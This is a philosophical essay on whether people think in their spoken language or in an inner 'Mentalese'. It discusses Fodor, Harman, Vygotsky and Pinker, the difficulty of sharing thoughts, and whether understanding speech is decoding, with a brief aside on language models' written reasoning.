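# Whether we think in the language we speak, and whether a mind can be decoded from what it says and does

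## The question and the words it needs

Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long disagreed about how thinking relates to speaking. Much of the disagreement is over whether a person thinks in the language she speaks or in some other medium whose contents she then has to put into words.

A woman looks out of her window in the morning, sees a wet street under a clear sky, and concludes that it rained in the night. She tells her husband, "It rained last night." Her sentence is in English, but the thought came first, if only by a second. The thought may have been in English too, so that she only had to say it aloud, or it may have had some other form that she then put into English.

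*Inner Speech and 'Pure' Thought* (Kompa, 2023) recounts that Plato seems to have assumed people think in natural language, while Augustine held that they think in a different kind of mental language. If thoughts were already English sentences, we might expect English speakers to share them easily, and we would need to explain why people have trouble finding words. The answer also affects how much an outsider can learn about a mind. Someone trying to infer another person's inner states from only their words and actions is a little like a codebreaker with an intercepted message. The difficulty depends partly on how closely the hidden original resembles the intercepted text.

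### Vehicles, contents and inner speech

The content of the woman's thought is what it represents, that it rained last night. Its vehicle is the state inside her that does the representing. Philosophers distinguish the two because one content can have many vehicles. The English word "cat" and the French word "chat", for example, share a content (*Inner Speech*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). A single sentence can likewise take the form of ink on paper, marks in stone or the positions of a row of switches (*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When the husband hears his wife speak, he learns the content of her thought but almost nothing about its vehicle.

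A medium of thought is the system of internal states in which a mind thinks. An outer language is a natural language that a person speaks or a machine writes, such as English or Quechua. The question about the woman is whether her medium of thought and her outer language are the same.

Maps are another candidate for the medium of thought. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way using cognitive maps, internal representations of the layout of a place. His colleagues scorned the idea for decades, but a broad consensus now holds that mammals navigate in roughly this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. However, the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. If people thought only in maps or pictures, it would therefore be hard to explain how the woman can think "if it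 didn't rain, then somebody washed the street" as easily as she can think that it rained.

Mentalese, or the language of thought, is a proposed medium of thought that can handle such cases because it has sentence-like structure, though it is not a natural language. Suppose a thinker has one Mentalese symbol for whales and another for mammals. She can combine them into a mental sentence that means that whales are mammals. If she also has a mental sentence that means that Moby Dick is a whale, a mechanical operation on the two can produce a third, which means that Moby Dick is a mammal. Mentalese has no sounds, and according to the theory, its users cannot observe it by looking inward.

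When people look inward, they often observe inner speech, the experience of silently saying words to oneself. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, describes it as a silent conversation with the self that many people report. If the woman heard the words "must have rained" in her head before she turned round, that was inner speech.

The English words in her head do not show that she was thinking in English. The linguist Ray Jackendoff accepts that such words occur but denies that they are the thought. On his view, the voice in the head consists of organised sounds, and the understanding that goes with them sits in a separate conceptual structure that never becomes conscious. The philosopher Keith Frankish gives inner speech a much larger part. He describes someone who wonders whether to accept an invitation to a party and silently asks what it will be like. The question brings back memories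 of earlier parties, from which the person predicts that a tiresome colleague will be there and silently concludes, "I can't face that". Frankish counts the inner sentences as parts of the thinking because the decision depended on them. Both accounts are consistent with the same experience, so we cannot tell from the experience alone which is right.

The absence of inner speech does not settle whether a thought used language. The psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey collected reports of people having a definite thought without being aware of words, images or any other symbols. These episodes look like thinking without language, but several philosophers, including Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique, interpret them as inner speech that the speaker broke off after forming the message and before giving it any sound.

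### Fodor's proposal

The modern debate dates from *The Language of Thought* (1975) by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Mental language had been a standard topic in the late Middle Ages, when William of Ockham analysed its grammar in detail, but it was then almost entirely neglected until Fodor revived it as part of psychology. He argued that the best theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension all describe the mind as computing, and that computing requires symbols, so anyone who accepts these theories should also accept that the mind uses symbols. He added that a child cannot learn a first spoken language unless she already has an inner language to learn it with.

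A third argument, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to a couple of pages of the same book, concerns what philosophers call the productivity of thought. A person can think new thoughts, apparently without limit. She can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter's daughter. Her brain is finite, so it cannot hold a separate ready-made state for each of these thoughts. But it could hold a small stock of basic symbols and rules that can be applied again to their own results. For example, a rule that turns any expression for a person into an expression for that person's daughter yields an endless series from the name "John". If the meaning of each complex symbol depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, such rules give a finite creature an unlimited range of thoughts. Fodor concluded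 that thought has parts and grammar, as sentences do.

The obvious objection is that nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts. Lives are finite, and people lose track of a phrase like "the daughter of the daughter of the daughter" after a few repetitions. Defenders reply that memory and lifespan impose these limits and that the underlying ability has none, but there can be no direct evidence of an ability that nobody ever fully exercises. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later offered an argument that doesn't depend on infinity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order.

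Neither argument favours Mentalese over English. English also has a finite vocabulary, rules that apply to their own results, and a sentence for each order of John and Mary. If the arguments work, they show that the medium of thought has sentence-like structure, and a person who thinks in English already has such a medium. Only Fodor's argument about children points to a separate inner language, and it concerns only what the child starts with. An adult might have begun with Mentalese and later added English to it.

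The argument from the best psychological theories has also weakened somewhat. In 1975 Fodor could claim that models built on language-like symbols were the only remotely plausible ones available. During the 1980s researchers developed neural networks, which do not require such symbols, so defenders of Mentalese have since had to argue that their explanations are better than rival ones.

### Three strengths of match

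"The woman's thought was in English" can mean several things, and arguments about language and thought often go wrong by proving a weak version of the claim and then relying on a strong one.

The strongest reading is identity, on which the medium of thought consists of the same words and grammar as the outer language. The vehicle of the woman's thought would then be the English sentence "It rained last night", or something with those words in it.

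Structural match requires only the same grammar. A code could replace every English word with an invented one and leave everything else alone, so that "it rained last night" becomes "po drevik sen malt". Each part of the original would have a counterpart with the same position and role. A medium of thought could likewise share the grammar of English but none of its words.

The weakest relation between thought and language is translatability, which requires only a reliable way to convert one into the other. A diagram can show a chess position, and so can a list of each piece and its square. Anyone who knows the rules can convert either into the other without error, but the diagram has no words, grammar or first item.

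Identity implies structural match, and structural match implies translatability, but neither implication holds in reverse. So the familiar fact that people regularly manage to say what they think supports only translatability. The woman had some way to get from her thought to a sentence with the right content, but that way could have been very short, because the sentence was already there, or long.

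Defenders of Mentalese hold that its complex symbols get their meanings from their parts, as in English. Most also think it has counterparts of "and", "not" and "if", but few would insist that it has English word order.

The claim that thought does match language is different from the claim that it must. The first is about how certain minds happen to work. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, treats the identity of thought and language as a claim of this kind. He compares it to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge, which scientists could not have deduced from the meaning of the word "lightning". The second claim is that things could not be otherwise, for instance that no creature could think without a language, or that nobody could express a thought that was not already in words.

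The second kind of claim, that all thought requires a language, is stronger and easier to refute, because a single thinking creature without a language would disprove it. In *What has language to do with perception?* (1978), Pylyshyn objects that if thinking takes place in the outer language, then animals and children who have not yet learned to talk cannot think. Dupre regards the matter as unsettled, because it is disputed whether animals have beliefs that they can combine with any other belief in reasoning. Even if Pylyshyn is right about animals and infants, the woman at the window may still think in English, since the objection doesn't address whether adult speakers think in their own language.

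### Who holds what

Pylyshyn names Quine, Sellars, Harman, Whorf and Humboldt as holding that people think in their outer language, but Whorf and Harman are uncertain examples. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf is best known for the idea that the particular language people speak shapes how they think, and a language could do that without being what they think in. The philosopher Gilbert Harman fits the view better, since he argued that learning a language adds it to the system one thinks with. Yet in *Is There Mental Representation?* (1978), he claimed only that some mental representation is in language. "Much, perhaps most, is not", he wrote, and he called the evidence even for the modest claim very weak. Hauser and the philosopher Christopher Gauker are clearer examples of the strong view. *Natural language and thought*, by Hauser, defends the proposition that people's languages of thought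 are public languages, and Gauker holds that all conceptual thought takes place in natural language.

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Wolfram Hinzen reach a similar-sounding conclusion by a different argument. By "language" they mean a system inside each speaker's head that builds grammatical structures. The speaker adds pronunciation, and perhaps even word order, later, when preparing a structure for speech. Chomsky has wavered over whether this inner system is the medium of thought, but in recent years has leaned towards saying it is. Hinzen argues for it outright. Part of the case is that grammar seems to limit what people can think. English speakers can say "Anton broke the bed", "the bed broke" and "Anton made the bed", but not "the bed made", and Dupre suggests that this last sentence is unthinkable as well as ungrammatical. That may not follow. A hearer who cannot tell which thought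 "the bed made" is supposed to express has learned something about the sentence, and can still think that somebody made the bed. The inner grammar that Chomsky and Hinzen identify with the medium of thought is also very different from English as the husband hears it, and all human beings may largely share it.

Fodor, Pylyshyn and the psychologist Steven Pinker hold that people think in a separate inner code. Pylyshyn's version requires concepts but no words, and he proposes the same code for perception and thought. According to Pinker, thought takes place in a silent medium of the brain, and speakers put it into words when they need to communicate. Narasimhan (1997), in *Steven Pinker on 'Mentalese'*, objected that Pinker's account passes over deep technical issues and explains nothing.

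Mixed views lie in between, including Harman's own 1978 statement. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended another in *Conscious thinking* (1998), which contrasted a communicative conception of language, on which it only carries thoughts from mind to mind, with a cognitive conception, on which it also takes part in thinking. He reported that most cognitive scientists worked with the first, but he defended a limited form of the second, for conscious thoughts that a sentence can state. He has since come to treat inner speech as the expression of a belief or judgment that exists apart from it. Fodor also allowed more than one medium of thought, since he believed that mental images could work alongside Mentalese. A person might well use words for some tasks, images for others and a wordless code for the rest, in which case the question of whether people think in language has no single answer.

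### The same question about a machine

The question also arises for language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, which take in text and produce more text. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit holds a number that depends on the numbers in the units feeding into it, with stronger connections counting for more. These numbers are called activations, and the model uses them to produce its next word. Given a hard problem, a model may write out several steps in English before it answers, and researchers call this text written reasoning, or chain of thought. The model then has English in its output and numbers inside, much as the woman spoke an English sentence while her brain was in some state. The written steps might correspond closely to the computation that produced the answer,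 or the computation might have been different. Some theorists would say that identity is impossible here, because they deny that networks contain anything with sentence-like parts. Others reply that a network can run a system of symbols, as a brain would have to if Fodor is right. In a machine, at least, the vehicles can be inspected. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation, but must still work out what the numbers represent.

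## Whether thoughts in English would be easy to share

People often struggle to say what they think, and this can look like a sign that their thoughts were not in words to begin with. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If people thought in English, they could share a thought just by saying it aloud, which is easy.
2. People often find it hard to share their thoughts.
3. So people do not think in English.

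"English" here stands for whatever language the person speaks. The argument has the same valid form as "if it had rained, the street would be wet; the street is dry; so it did not rain". But the word "often" limits the conclusion. If some thoughts are hard to share and others are easy, the argument shows at most that the hard ones are not in English. Someone who holds, as Harman did in 1978, that only part of thinking is in language could accept this without changing their view.

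### Sentences that come out wrong

Pinker gives an everyday example of the difficulty in *The Language Instinct* (1994). Everyone has said or written a sentence and then realised that it was not quite right. He infers that there must be a "what we meant to say" that differs from what we said. *On Mentalese* (Gaynor, 1995) quotes the passage at length.

The speaker seems to be comparing her sentence with something, and a sentence always matches itself, so what she meant was not the sentence she uttered. It could still have been another English sentence. Silby (2000) gives an example in *Revealing the Language of Thought*, a thesis defending the view that we think in natural language. While watching a film in which a young actress with grey dye in her hair played an old woman, he remarked, "Her hair isn't really that dark", and at once corrected "dark" to "light". What he had meant to say differed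 from what he said by one word, and both versions were English. Silby suggests that he had two related thoughts, that the hair wasn't really light and that it was really dark, and that they merged as he spoke.

Pinker also observes that people usually remember the gist of what they hear and forget the exact words. They coin new words, children learn their first words, and translators carry meanings from one language to another. He asks how any of this could happen if thought depended on words. The point about gist matters for sharing thoughts because a listener who retells a story in her own words seems to have received something other than the words she heard.

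The philosopher David Cole replied to Pinker in 1999. According to Silby, Cole argues that explaining gist through Mentalese leads to a regress. If two English sentences mean the same because a single Mentalese sentence lies behind both, we still have to explain why the Mentalese sentence means the same as each of them. If sameness of meaning always requires a further item, another item must lie behind the Mentalese sentence, and so on without end. A defender of Mentalese can stop the regress by supposing that Mentalese gets its meaning in a different way, perhaps through its connections with things in the world. But then two English sentences might also get the same meaning through such connections, without Mentalese.

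Cole's reply leaves open what people store when they forget the exact words. Silby proposes that they store either a different English sentence or fragments and a recipe for rebuilding the original. He compares the recipe to a compressed file, which a computer must unpack before any program can work on it.

Cole's example of a new phrase is "rock 'n' roll", which caught on because of its sound. Silby adds that if people had formed the phrase in Mentalese and then translated it, they would have had no reason to put those two words together. This argument seems weaker, because someone who translates poetry can choose words for their sound, and a person who thinks in Mentalese could do the same when she needs a catchy name.

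In *Pinker on the thinker*, Cole also discusses Pinker's example of people who have no language and yet rebuild broken locks. He accepts that this may be evidence of visual imagery but denies that it is evidence of Mentalese, since spiders build marvellous things and nobody concludes that they think in "spiderese". Similarly, he argues that if Albert Einstein's thoughts were entirely visual, as Einstein's claim to think in images might suggest, they are as much a problem for Mentalese as for English. So Pinker's evidence shows at most that some thinking goes on outside English, and the medium could be pictures, maps or something else.

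### The argument from fluent speech

People also speak easily a good deal of the time, which suggests an argument for the opposite conclusion:

1. If people thought in a medium other than English, they would have to translate each thought before saying it, and translation takes time and effort.
2. People often speak fluently and without planning.
3. So people think in English.

A man whose wife asks where he left the keys says "on the hall table" at once, with no sense of having composed a sentence. Harman calls such speech "thinking out loud". Silby observes that people reporting their thoughts say the same words they experienced inwardly. He also borrows an exercise from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked readers to think that it might rain tomorrow and then to think the same thing without the words. Silby believes that nobody can do it. It is easy to picture rain, but the picture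 doesn't show that the rain would fall tomorrow or that it is only possible.

Silby also appeals to economy, arguing that if a mind can think in the language it speaks, it doesn't need to use resources on translation. Hauser appeals to economy too, and to what he calls the "streetlight principle", that we should search first where the light is good. Because outer languages are the only ones we can observe, he argues, we should look for them in thought before we look for anything hidden. This is sensible advice about where to search first, but it doesn't make it more likely that we think in an outer language.

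Both arguments rest on familiar facts. The man who answered at once about the keys may need a full minute to explain why he disliked a film. If both arguments held for all his thoughts, he would think in English and not think in English. So either at least one argument starts from a false claim about what would make thoughts easy or hard to share, or each applies only to some of his thoughts.

### How an English thought can be hard to share

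Suppose the words "he'll be late again" go through Anna's head as she lays a table. Suppose also that these words are her thought, with no Mentalese behind them, and that a machine reads them aloud to a stranger, who hears every word correctly. The stranger learns that some man will be late for something and has been late before. He doesn't learn that the man is Anna's brother Tom, that the occasion is their mother's birthday dinner, or that "again" refers to last year. He may also misunderstand "late", because in Anna's family nobody counts as late until the soup is cold. He can't tell whether Anna is annoyed or is only working out when to light the oven.

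To tell the stranger what she has in mind, Anna would have to say something like "My brother Tom will arrive after our mother's birthday dinner has started, as he did last year", and then explain about the soup. Her sister, in the kitchen with her, would understand "late again", or even a glance at the clock. Anna's thought is the same English sentence in both cases, but she has to say more to the stranger because the stranger knows less.

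The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky believed that inner speech is nearly always abbreviated in this way. Because nobody can hear silent speech, he studied how children talk aloud to themselves as they play, which he took to be an early, audible form of inner speech (*Thinking and Speech*, 1934). He found that at three, this talk hardly differs from what children say to others. By seven, it differs most and is hardest for others to follow, although children produce much less of it. They drop the subject of the sentence and keep the predicate, so a child doing a jigsaw says "fits" instead of "this piece fits".

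Vygotsky extended the trend and supposed that inner speech consists of predicates alone. He extrapolated a long way from what children say aloud to what adults say silently, and other evidence suggests that he went too far. *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, by Martínez-Manrique and Vicente, cites a comparison of people with schizophrenia who hear voices and healthy people, in which both groups were most likely to report thinking in full sentences. Inner speech also varies greatly from person to person, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But the argument against thinking in English requires English thoughts to be easy to share in general, so even occasional abbreviation is a problem for it.

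Vygotsky's experiments also suggest that speakers can overlook how much their listeners are missing. He placed children among others who were deaf or who spoke a different language. Most of the children stopped talking to themselves, and the rest did so about an eighth as much as before, on average. He concluded that children normally talk to themselves under the illusion that those around them understand. They might simply talk less around people who can't answer. But if Vygotsky was right, a child can think she has shared a thought when she has said only part of it.

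Adults also abbreviate when they know a listener shares their situation. People waiting for the "B" tram who see it approach say "coming" or simply "B". In Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, Levin chalks only the first letter of each word in a long question, and Kitty reads it correctly because she already knows what he must want to ask. Vygotsky adds that Tolstoy declared his love to his future wife in the same way. Vygotsky contrasts these cases with a comic verse in which two deaf men appear before a deaf judge. One complains about a stolen cow, the other replies about a meadow, and the judge blames a girl. The men speak in whole sentences but don't understand each other. Vygotsky thinks writing has to be the most complete form of language because the reader is somewhere else and cannot fill the gaps from the scene. How easily people share a thought therefore depends heavily on what they both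 already know, whatever medium the thought is in.

Two people who attach different content to the same word can fail to understand each other even when they speak at length, as Anna and the stranger would over "late". Speakers also have to choose what to say. While Anna lays the table, she may be expecting Tom to be late, worrying about her mother and remembering last year's quarrel. Even if all of this were in English, she could say only one word at a time, so she would have to pick what to mention and put it in order. Vygotsky remarked that an orator may spend several minutes developing one thought.

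These replies defend the idea of thinking in English against the argument, but they create another problem. If the only words in Anna's head are "he'll be late again", something other than the words must make the thought about Tom. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente argue that an inner fragment such as "the meeting!" is clear to the thinker because she is both speaker and hearer and has all the context. But the fragment still needs interpretation, and they infer that the words do not carry the thought. They compare inner speech to a chairperson telling a speaker "no time" when she could just as well have pointed at her watch. In their view, the words draw the thinker's attention to a thought that is in some other form.

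A defender of thinking in English might reply that Anna has a complete sentence about Tom in her mind and is conscious of only part of it. But then she would have the complete sentence ready for the stranger, and sharing it ought to be easy. A better reply is that her thought consists of English words and her circumstances determine whom she means. When Anna says "he" aloud to her sister, the word refers to Tom because they have just been talking about him, and the same may be true when she says it silently. Anna has to compose a description of the situation for the stranger because she never needed one herself.

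Vygotsky would probably not have accepted this defence. He called inner speech to a large extent "thinking in pure meanings", and said that words die in it as they bring forth thought. His work is good evidence that the words in people's heads are fragmentary, but he didn't believe those words were the whole of thinking.

### How a thought in another medium can be easy to share

Translation can be fast and easy, though the argument from fluent speech relies on its being slow or laborious. A compiler, for example, is a program that converts what a programmer writes into instructions for a machine. It converts the line `total = price + tax` into an instruction to fetch the first number, another to add the second to it, and a third to store the result. This takes a fraction of a second and no ingenuity, because the compiler has a rule for every expression that the programming language allows.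 The instructions look nothing like the original line, and the programmer may never see them.

The brain might produce speech in a similar way. Proudfoot (2009) quotes Pinker's view that knowing a language is knowing how to translate Mentalese into strings of words and back. A speaker who has practised this since infancy could do it quickly and without awareness, much as she works out distances without noticing when she reaches for a cup. The man who said "on the hall table" would have noticed no delay. Silby's complaint about wasted resources has little force against this unless we know how much processing the translation takes, and we can't infer that from speakers not feeling any effort.

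However, the more automatic the translation is, the less sentences that come out wrong support Pinker's view. A compiler translates without having to search for the right instruction. If Mentalese were always turned into English that way, people who thought in Mentalese would share their thoughts easily, and the difficulty of finding words would be as surprising for Pinker as for his opponents. He has to suppose that the translation is usually automatic but sometimes fails, while a defender of thinking in English has to suppose that inner sentences are sometimes complete and sometimes not. The table gives a case of each kind.

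| | Sharing is easy | Sharing is hard |
|---|---|---|
| The medium of thought is English | Anna thinks "he'll be late again" and says it to her sister, who knows whom she means. | Anna thinks the same words, but the stranger needs the names, the occasion and her sense of "late". |
| The medium of thought is not English | Anna has a wordless thought about Tom, and her brain turns it into a suitable sentence automatically. | Anna pictures exactly how Tom comes through a door when he is late, and no sentence she tries seems to capture it. |

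### Whether there was a thought to share

A person who cannot find the words may not yet have a finished thought. A letter to the editors of *Inference* describes how its writer began planning a response to a book review. Blurred images formed, along with words and pieces of incomplete sentences, and the writer couldn't tell which came first. The opening sentence the writer pictured did not resemble the one that appeared. This is only one person's recollection, but many people who write will recognise it. If it is accurate, the writer was at first still forming a thought rather than struggling to share a finished one.

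Peter Carruthers explained the tip-of-the-tongue experience along these lines in 1996, as Silby recounts. In his account, the speaker has trouble forming the thought she wants, so she forms and expresses a slightly different one. Pinker could ask how she knows a better thought is available unless she already has it, but people often recognise a solution they didn't have in advance. Someone doing a crossword knows "piano" is wrong if the answer has six letters, and she will recognise the right word when she finds it. Likewise, a speaker could notice that her sentence leaves something out before she has a complete one.

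Christopher Gauker had offered three other explanations in 1992. The speaker may have had a sentence ready and forgotten it. She may have a mental image that is hard to describe, like one from a disjointed dream. Or she may have nothing to say, but want an opinion on the subject and be unwilling to admit to herself that she lacks one. If the explanation by images is right, part of what she has in mind is not in English, which fits the view that people reason mainly in English better than the view that they always do.

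Sometimes only a name is missing. Silby describes asking people to name a navigator's instrument that uses mirrors and a graduated arc of 60 degrees to measure the angular distance between objects. Most have difficulty recalling the word "sextant", even if they can picture the instrument and know that they know the word. They have the whole description in English, so their difficulty does not suggest that they are thinking in anything else.

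Other cases are harder to explain in this way. Imagine a cook who tastes a soup, cannot say what is wrong with it and reaches for the lemon. Her guest suggests that it needs salt, and she says no. He suggests that it is too sweet, and she says that's it. She reached for the lemon and rejected the first suggestion before she had the words, so she seems to have had something definite in mind. But it may have been a remembered taste, so the case counts against the view that everything in the mind is in English without supporting the view that she had a sentence in Mentalese.

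### How much weight the evidence has

Neither argument is a proof, since every combination in the table is possible, but they may still make their conclusions more probable. An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is, and the strength of the support depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose, for illustration, that people who think in another medium struggle for words in one remark out of ten, and people who think in English struggle in one out of fifteen. A struggle is then 1.5 times as likely if the speaker thinks in another medium. Someone who began by regarding the two hypotheses as equally likely, and then heard a speaker struggle once, should raise the probability that the speaker thinks in another medium from 50% to 60%. One fluent remark would be much weaker evidence for English. It is only about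 1.04 times as likely if the speaker thinks in English (14/15 compared with 9/10), so it would raise the probability of English from 50% to about 51%.

With these numbers, 150 remarks would contain about fifteen struggles if the speaker thought in another medium and about ten if she thought in English, so a long enough record would distinguish the two. But I know of no way to derive such rates from either hypothesis, and both can accommodate almost any rate. A defender of Mentalese can explain fewer struggles than expected by supposing that the translation is more reliable, and a defender of English can explain more by supposing that inner speech is more abbreviated. Gaynor complains that Mentalese resembles the ether of early physics, a notion so broad that it can cover holes in any theory that uses it. The same complaint applies to an inner English that can be as fragmentary as its defenders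 need.

The kind of difficulty is more informative than the amount. Anna's trouble with the stranger is almost no evidence about what she thinks in, because she would have to supply the background in any case. Lacking the word "sextant" is only slightly better evidence. Cases like the cook's are the ones that matter. The speaker knows every word she needs and the listener shares her situation, yet she rejects one sentence after another while acting on something definite. We would not expect this if her every thought were an English sentence. Such cases are moderately good evidence that some thinking is in another medium, but very weak evidence against the view that much of it is in English.

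Fluent speech is evidence for thinking in English mainly if the alternative is that speakers translate their thoughts slowly and with effort, and a believer in Mentalese need not accept that they do. Silby concedes that neither side can prove its case, and he chooses English because one language in the mind is simpler than two. That is a reasonable way to choose, provided that thinking in English can explain everything Mentalese was proposed to explain.

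## Whether understanding speech means translating it

A listener has the speaker's task in reverse. If Anna thinks in Mentalese and has to put her thought into English to say it, her sister has to get it out of English again to think it. According to the decoding view, this happens whenever people talk. Suppose Ben tells Ruth that the door is shut:

1. Ben has a thought, in his medium of thought, with the content that the door is shut.
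2. His mind converts the thought into the English sentence "The door is shut".
3. He pronounces the sentence, and the sound reaches Ruth.
4. Ruth recognises the English words, and her mind converts the sentence into her own medium of thought.
5. She now has a thought with the same content as Ben's.

English appears only between Ben's thoughts and Ruth's. If they had been speaking Russian, the conversions between thought and speech would have been different, but the thoughts could have been the same.

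The philosopher John Locke gave an early statement of this view. In *Of the Signification of Words*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he describes a person's thoughts as "all within his own breast, invisible and hidden from others". He thought people therefore needed outward signs for their ideas, and that articulate sounds suited the purpose best because people can make them quickly and in great variety. In *Of Words*, Locke observes that making these sounds is not enough for language, because parrots can learn to make them too.

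Even if each word stands for an idea, that doesn't explain how a hearer understands a sentence she has never heard before. In the 1960s the philosopher Jerrold Katz, working partly with Fodor, proposed that a hearer has a mental dictionary, which gives one or more "readings" for each word, and a set of rules for combining readings. When Ruth hears "The door is shut", she first works out its grammar, which groups "the" with "door" and "is" with "shut". The rules combine the readings of the words in each group, and then combine the results into a reading of the whole sentence. Because the rules apply to any grammatical arrangement of words in the dictionary, she can understand "Hippopotami are graceful" the first time she hears it. Harman, who describes the proposal in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), points out that it amounts to a theory of how to translate English into Mentalese.

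### Harman's alternative

Harman argued against the view that understanding speech means translating it in *Language, thought, and communication* (1975). On his incorporation view, someone who learns English adds it to the system she thinks with. If Ben believes that the door is shut, he is in a mental state that includes the sentence "The door is shut". When he says the sentence, Ruth comes to share his thought by using the same sentence in her own thinking. She has to recognise the words and their grammar, but she doesn't have to convert them into anything else. If Ben is being ironic, she needs one more simple step, such as taking him to mean the opposite.

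Harman claims only that when two English speakers communicate successfully, they normally both think with the English sentence. His claim allows that animals and infants may have other ways of thinking that the door is shut, and that Ruth may have them too. To deal with ambiguity, he says that people think with what he calls "sentences under analysis", whose grammar the thinker has already settled.

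Harman accepts that people can use a language as a code, as a beginner in Russian may do by matching each phrase with an English one. But he thinks a child learning her first language gains a means of having thoughts that she could not have had before. This is easiest to see in mathematics, where a student doesn't already have thoughts about logarithms and then learn the words for them. Harman counts this as an advantage of his view, which explains why learning a language makes new thoughts possible, whereas the decoding view needs an extra principle to do so.

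In *Language Learning*, the next essay in the same book, Harman uses writing and translation to explain what it could mean for a thought to be "in" English. Each spoken English word has a written counterpart, and a written sentence keeps those counterparts in the same order. English and Russian don't correspond word for word in this way, although people can translate between them. On the incorporation view, in its simplest form, thoughts are related to English sentences as writing is to speech, while on the decoding view they are related as Russian is to English. Harman therefore needs thoughts to match sentences at least in structure, but the parts of a thought need not occur one after another, just as the words of a written sentence are all on the page at once.

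### Four observations and a difficulty about children

Harman's 1978 essay gives four reasons to believe that learning a language changes the system of mental representation by adding the language to it.

First, people who learn a second language eventually stop translating and begin, as they put it, to think in it. This fits the incorporation view and the decoding view equally well. A beginner in Russian converts Russian into English, and according to Katz she must then convert the English into Mentalese. When she becomes fluent, she may drop English and convert Russian into Mentalese directly. She would notice only that she had stopped translating into English, because she was never aware of converting anything into Mentalese.

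Harman also observes that learning a new branch of physics or mathematics seems inseparable from learning its vocabulary. A decoding theorist can say that the student acquires a new Mentalese symbol together with the word, but then has to explain where the symbol came from. This is a serious problem, and Pylyshyn admits that nobody has the beginnings of an explanation of how a completely new concept could arise. But having the word doesn't solve the problem, since a student can repeat "entropy" for weeks without understanding it. On Harman's own account, she understands the word when she can use it in reasoning, and we still need to explain how she gained that ability.

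His third observation is that giving things arbitrary labels seems to immediately change how people perceive them. For example, someone who learns the names of two similar birds may begin to see how they differ. The names may have become part of her medium of thought, but they may only have prompted her to look more carefully. The fourth is that people usually talk without planning their remarks, but we would also expect this if they translated their thoughts quickly and automatically.

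Harman called his explanation "quite unspecific" and the evidence for it very weak, but he thought the evidence for mental representation of any kind was about as weak. Nearly everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, yet few people have ever represented that sum in their minds. We credit them with the belief because they would give the answer at once if asked. Harman worried that all beliefs might be like this, consisting only of abilities to respond in suitable ways. In that case Ruth could believe that the door is shut without having a sentence in her head in any language, and she would have nothing to decode Ben's words into. But he was strongly inclined to think that if there is mental representation at all, some of it is almost certainly in language.

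In *Language Learning*, Harman reports evidence against his 1975 position. Shipley, Smith and Gleitman found in 1969 that young children who leave out small words when they talk are more likely to obey a complete command than one in their own clipped style. A child who says "throw ball", for instance, would respond better to "throw me the ball". If she thinks in clipped sentences, it is hard to see why she understands complete ones more easily. If she thinks in complete sentences, she is not simply thinking aloud when she speaks. Harman concluded that the 1975 version "appears to be false" and that both speaking and understanding involve some conversion.

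He may have conceded more than he needed to. The child could have a complete English sentence in mind and be unable to pronounce all of it. The experiment would then show that her speech is an imperfect copy of her thought, but not that she was thinking in something other than English.

Harman moved to a weaker version, in which hearers do convert speech into something else, but the result still consists largely of words of their own language in grammatical relations to one another. He defended it with an argument about translation. Translating a sentence from one language into a second, and then from the second into a third, may give a different result from the best direct translation into the third. If each translation expressed exactly the same language-neutral thought as its original, both routes should lead to the same thought. A decoding theorist could reply that translators often use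 the nearest available sentence, so small differences add up, even though each sentence expresses a definite thought in Mentalese. Harman thought his weaker version was more promising but didn't claim to have settled the matter. He also doubted that brain research could help, because a neural mechanism that fits one view could probably be described in the terms of the other.

### Whether hearers build meanings from parts

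Katz's theory is an example of compositional semantics, which derives the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words and the way they are arranged. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued in 1965 that any learnable language must be compositional. Otherwise, however many sentences a learner had mastered, there would always be others whose meanings she could not work out.

Harman replied that this argument assumes the decoding view. If Ruth has to work out a Mentalese equivalent for every English sentence she hears, she needs general rules to do it. But if she thinks in English, she can understand a new sentence by hearing it with the right grammar and using it without translation. He concluded that compositional semantics makes sense only on the decoding view, a view he thought implausible.

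Harman raised a similar problem for Davidson's theory. According to that theory, a speaker understands "Snow is white" by knowing that it is true if and only if snow is white. To know this, she needs some way to represent snow's being white. If she uses the English words "snow is white", the explanation is circular. If she uses Mentalese, we still have to explain what the Mentalese means. Harman placed Davidson among those who think language is mainly for communication and Wilfrid Sellars among those who think it is mainly for thought. Gauker (2026) sees more in common between them, because both analysed meaning in terms of translation, though both might have denied it.

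Harman's conclusion doesn't follow, because the content of a sentence may depend on its parts even if no hearer ever calculates it from them. Suppose Ruth hears that hippopotami are graceful and immediately infers that some heavy animals are graceful. She can draw the right inferences from the sentence even though she has never used it before. The obvious explanation is that "hippopotami" and "graceful" make the same contribution to this sentence as they do to others. This explanation is compositional, and it works equally well if Ruth thinks in English.

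Some of Harman's other writing supports this. In his 1978 essay he writes that what a mental state represents must surely depend on how its elements are combined, as in a sentence. In the 1999 book he holds that words and concepts have uses in thinking, but whole sentences do not. If so, a new sentence's role in Ruth's thinking has to come from the uses of its words. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, also hold that a medium of thought must be compositional, because, as Fodor argues, people can think new thoughts without limit. Harman may be right that fluent hearers don't assemble a translation, but the theory of thought would still need compositional semantics.

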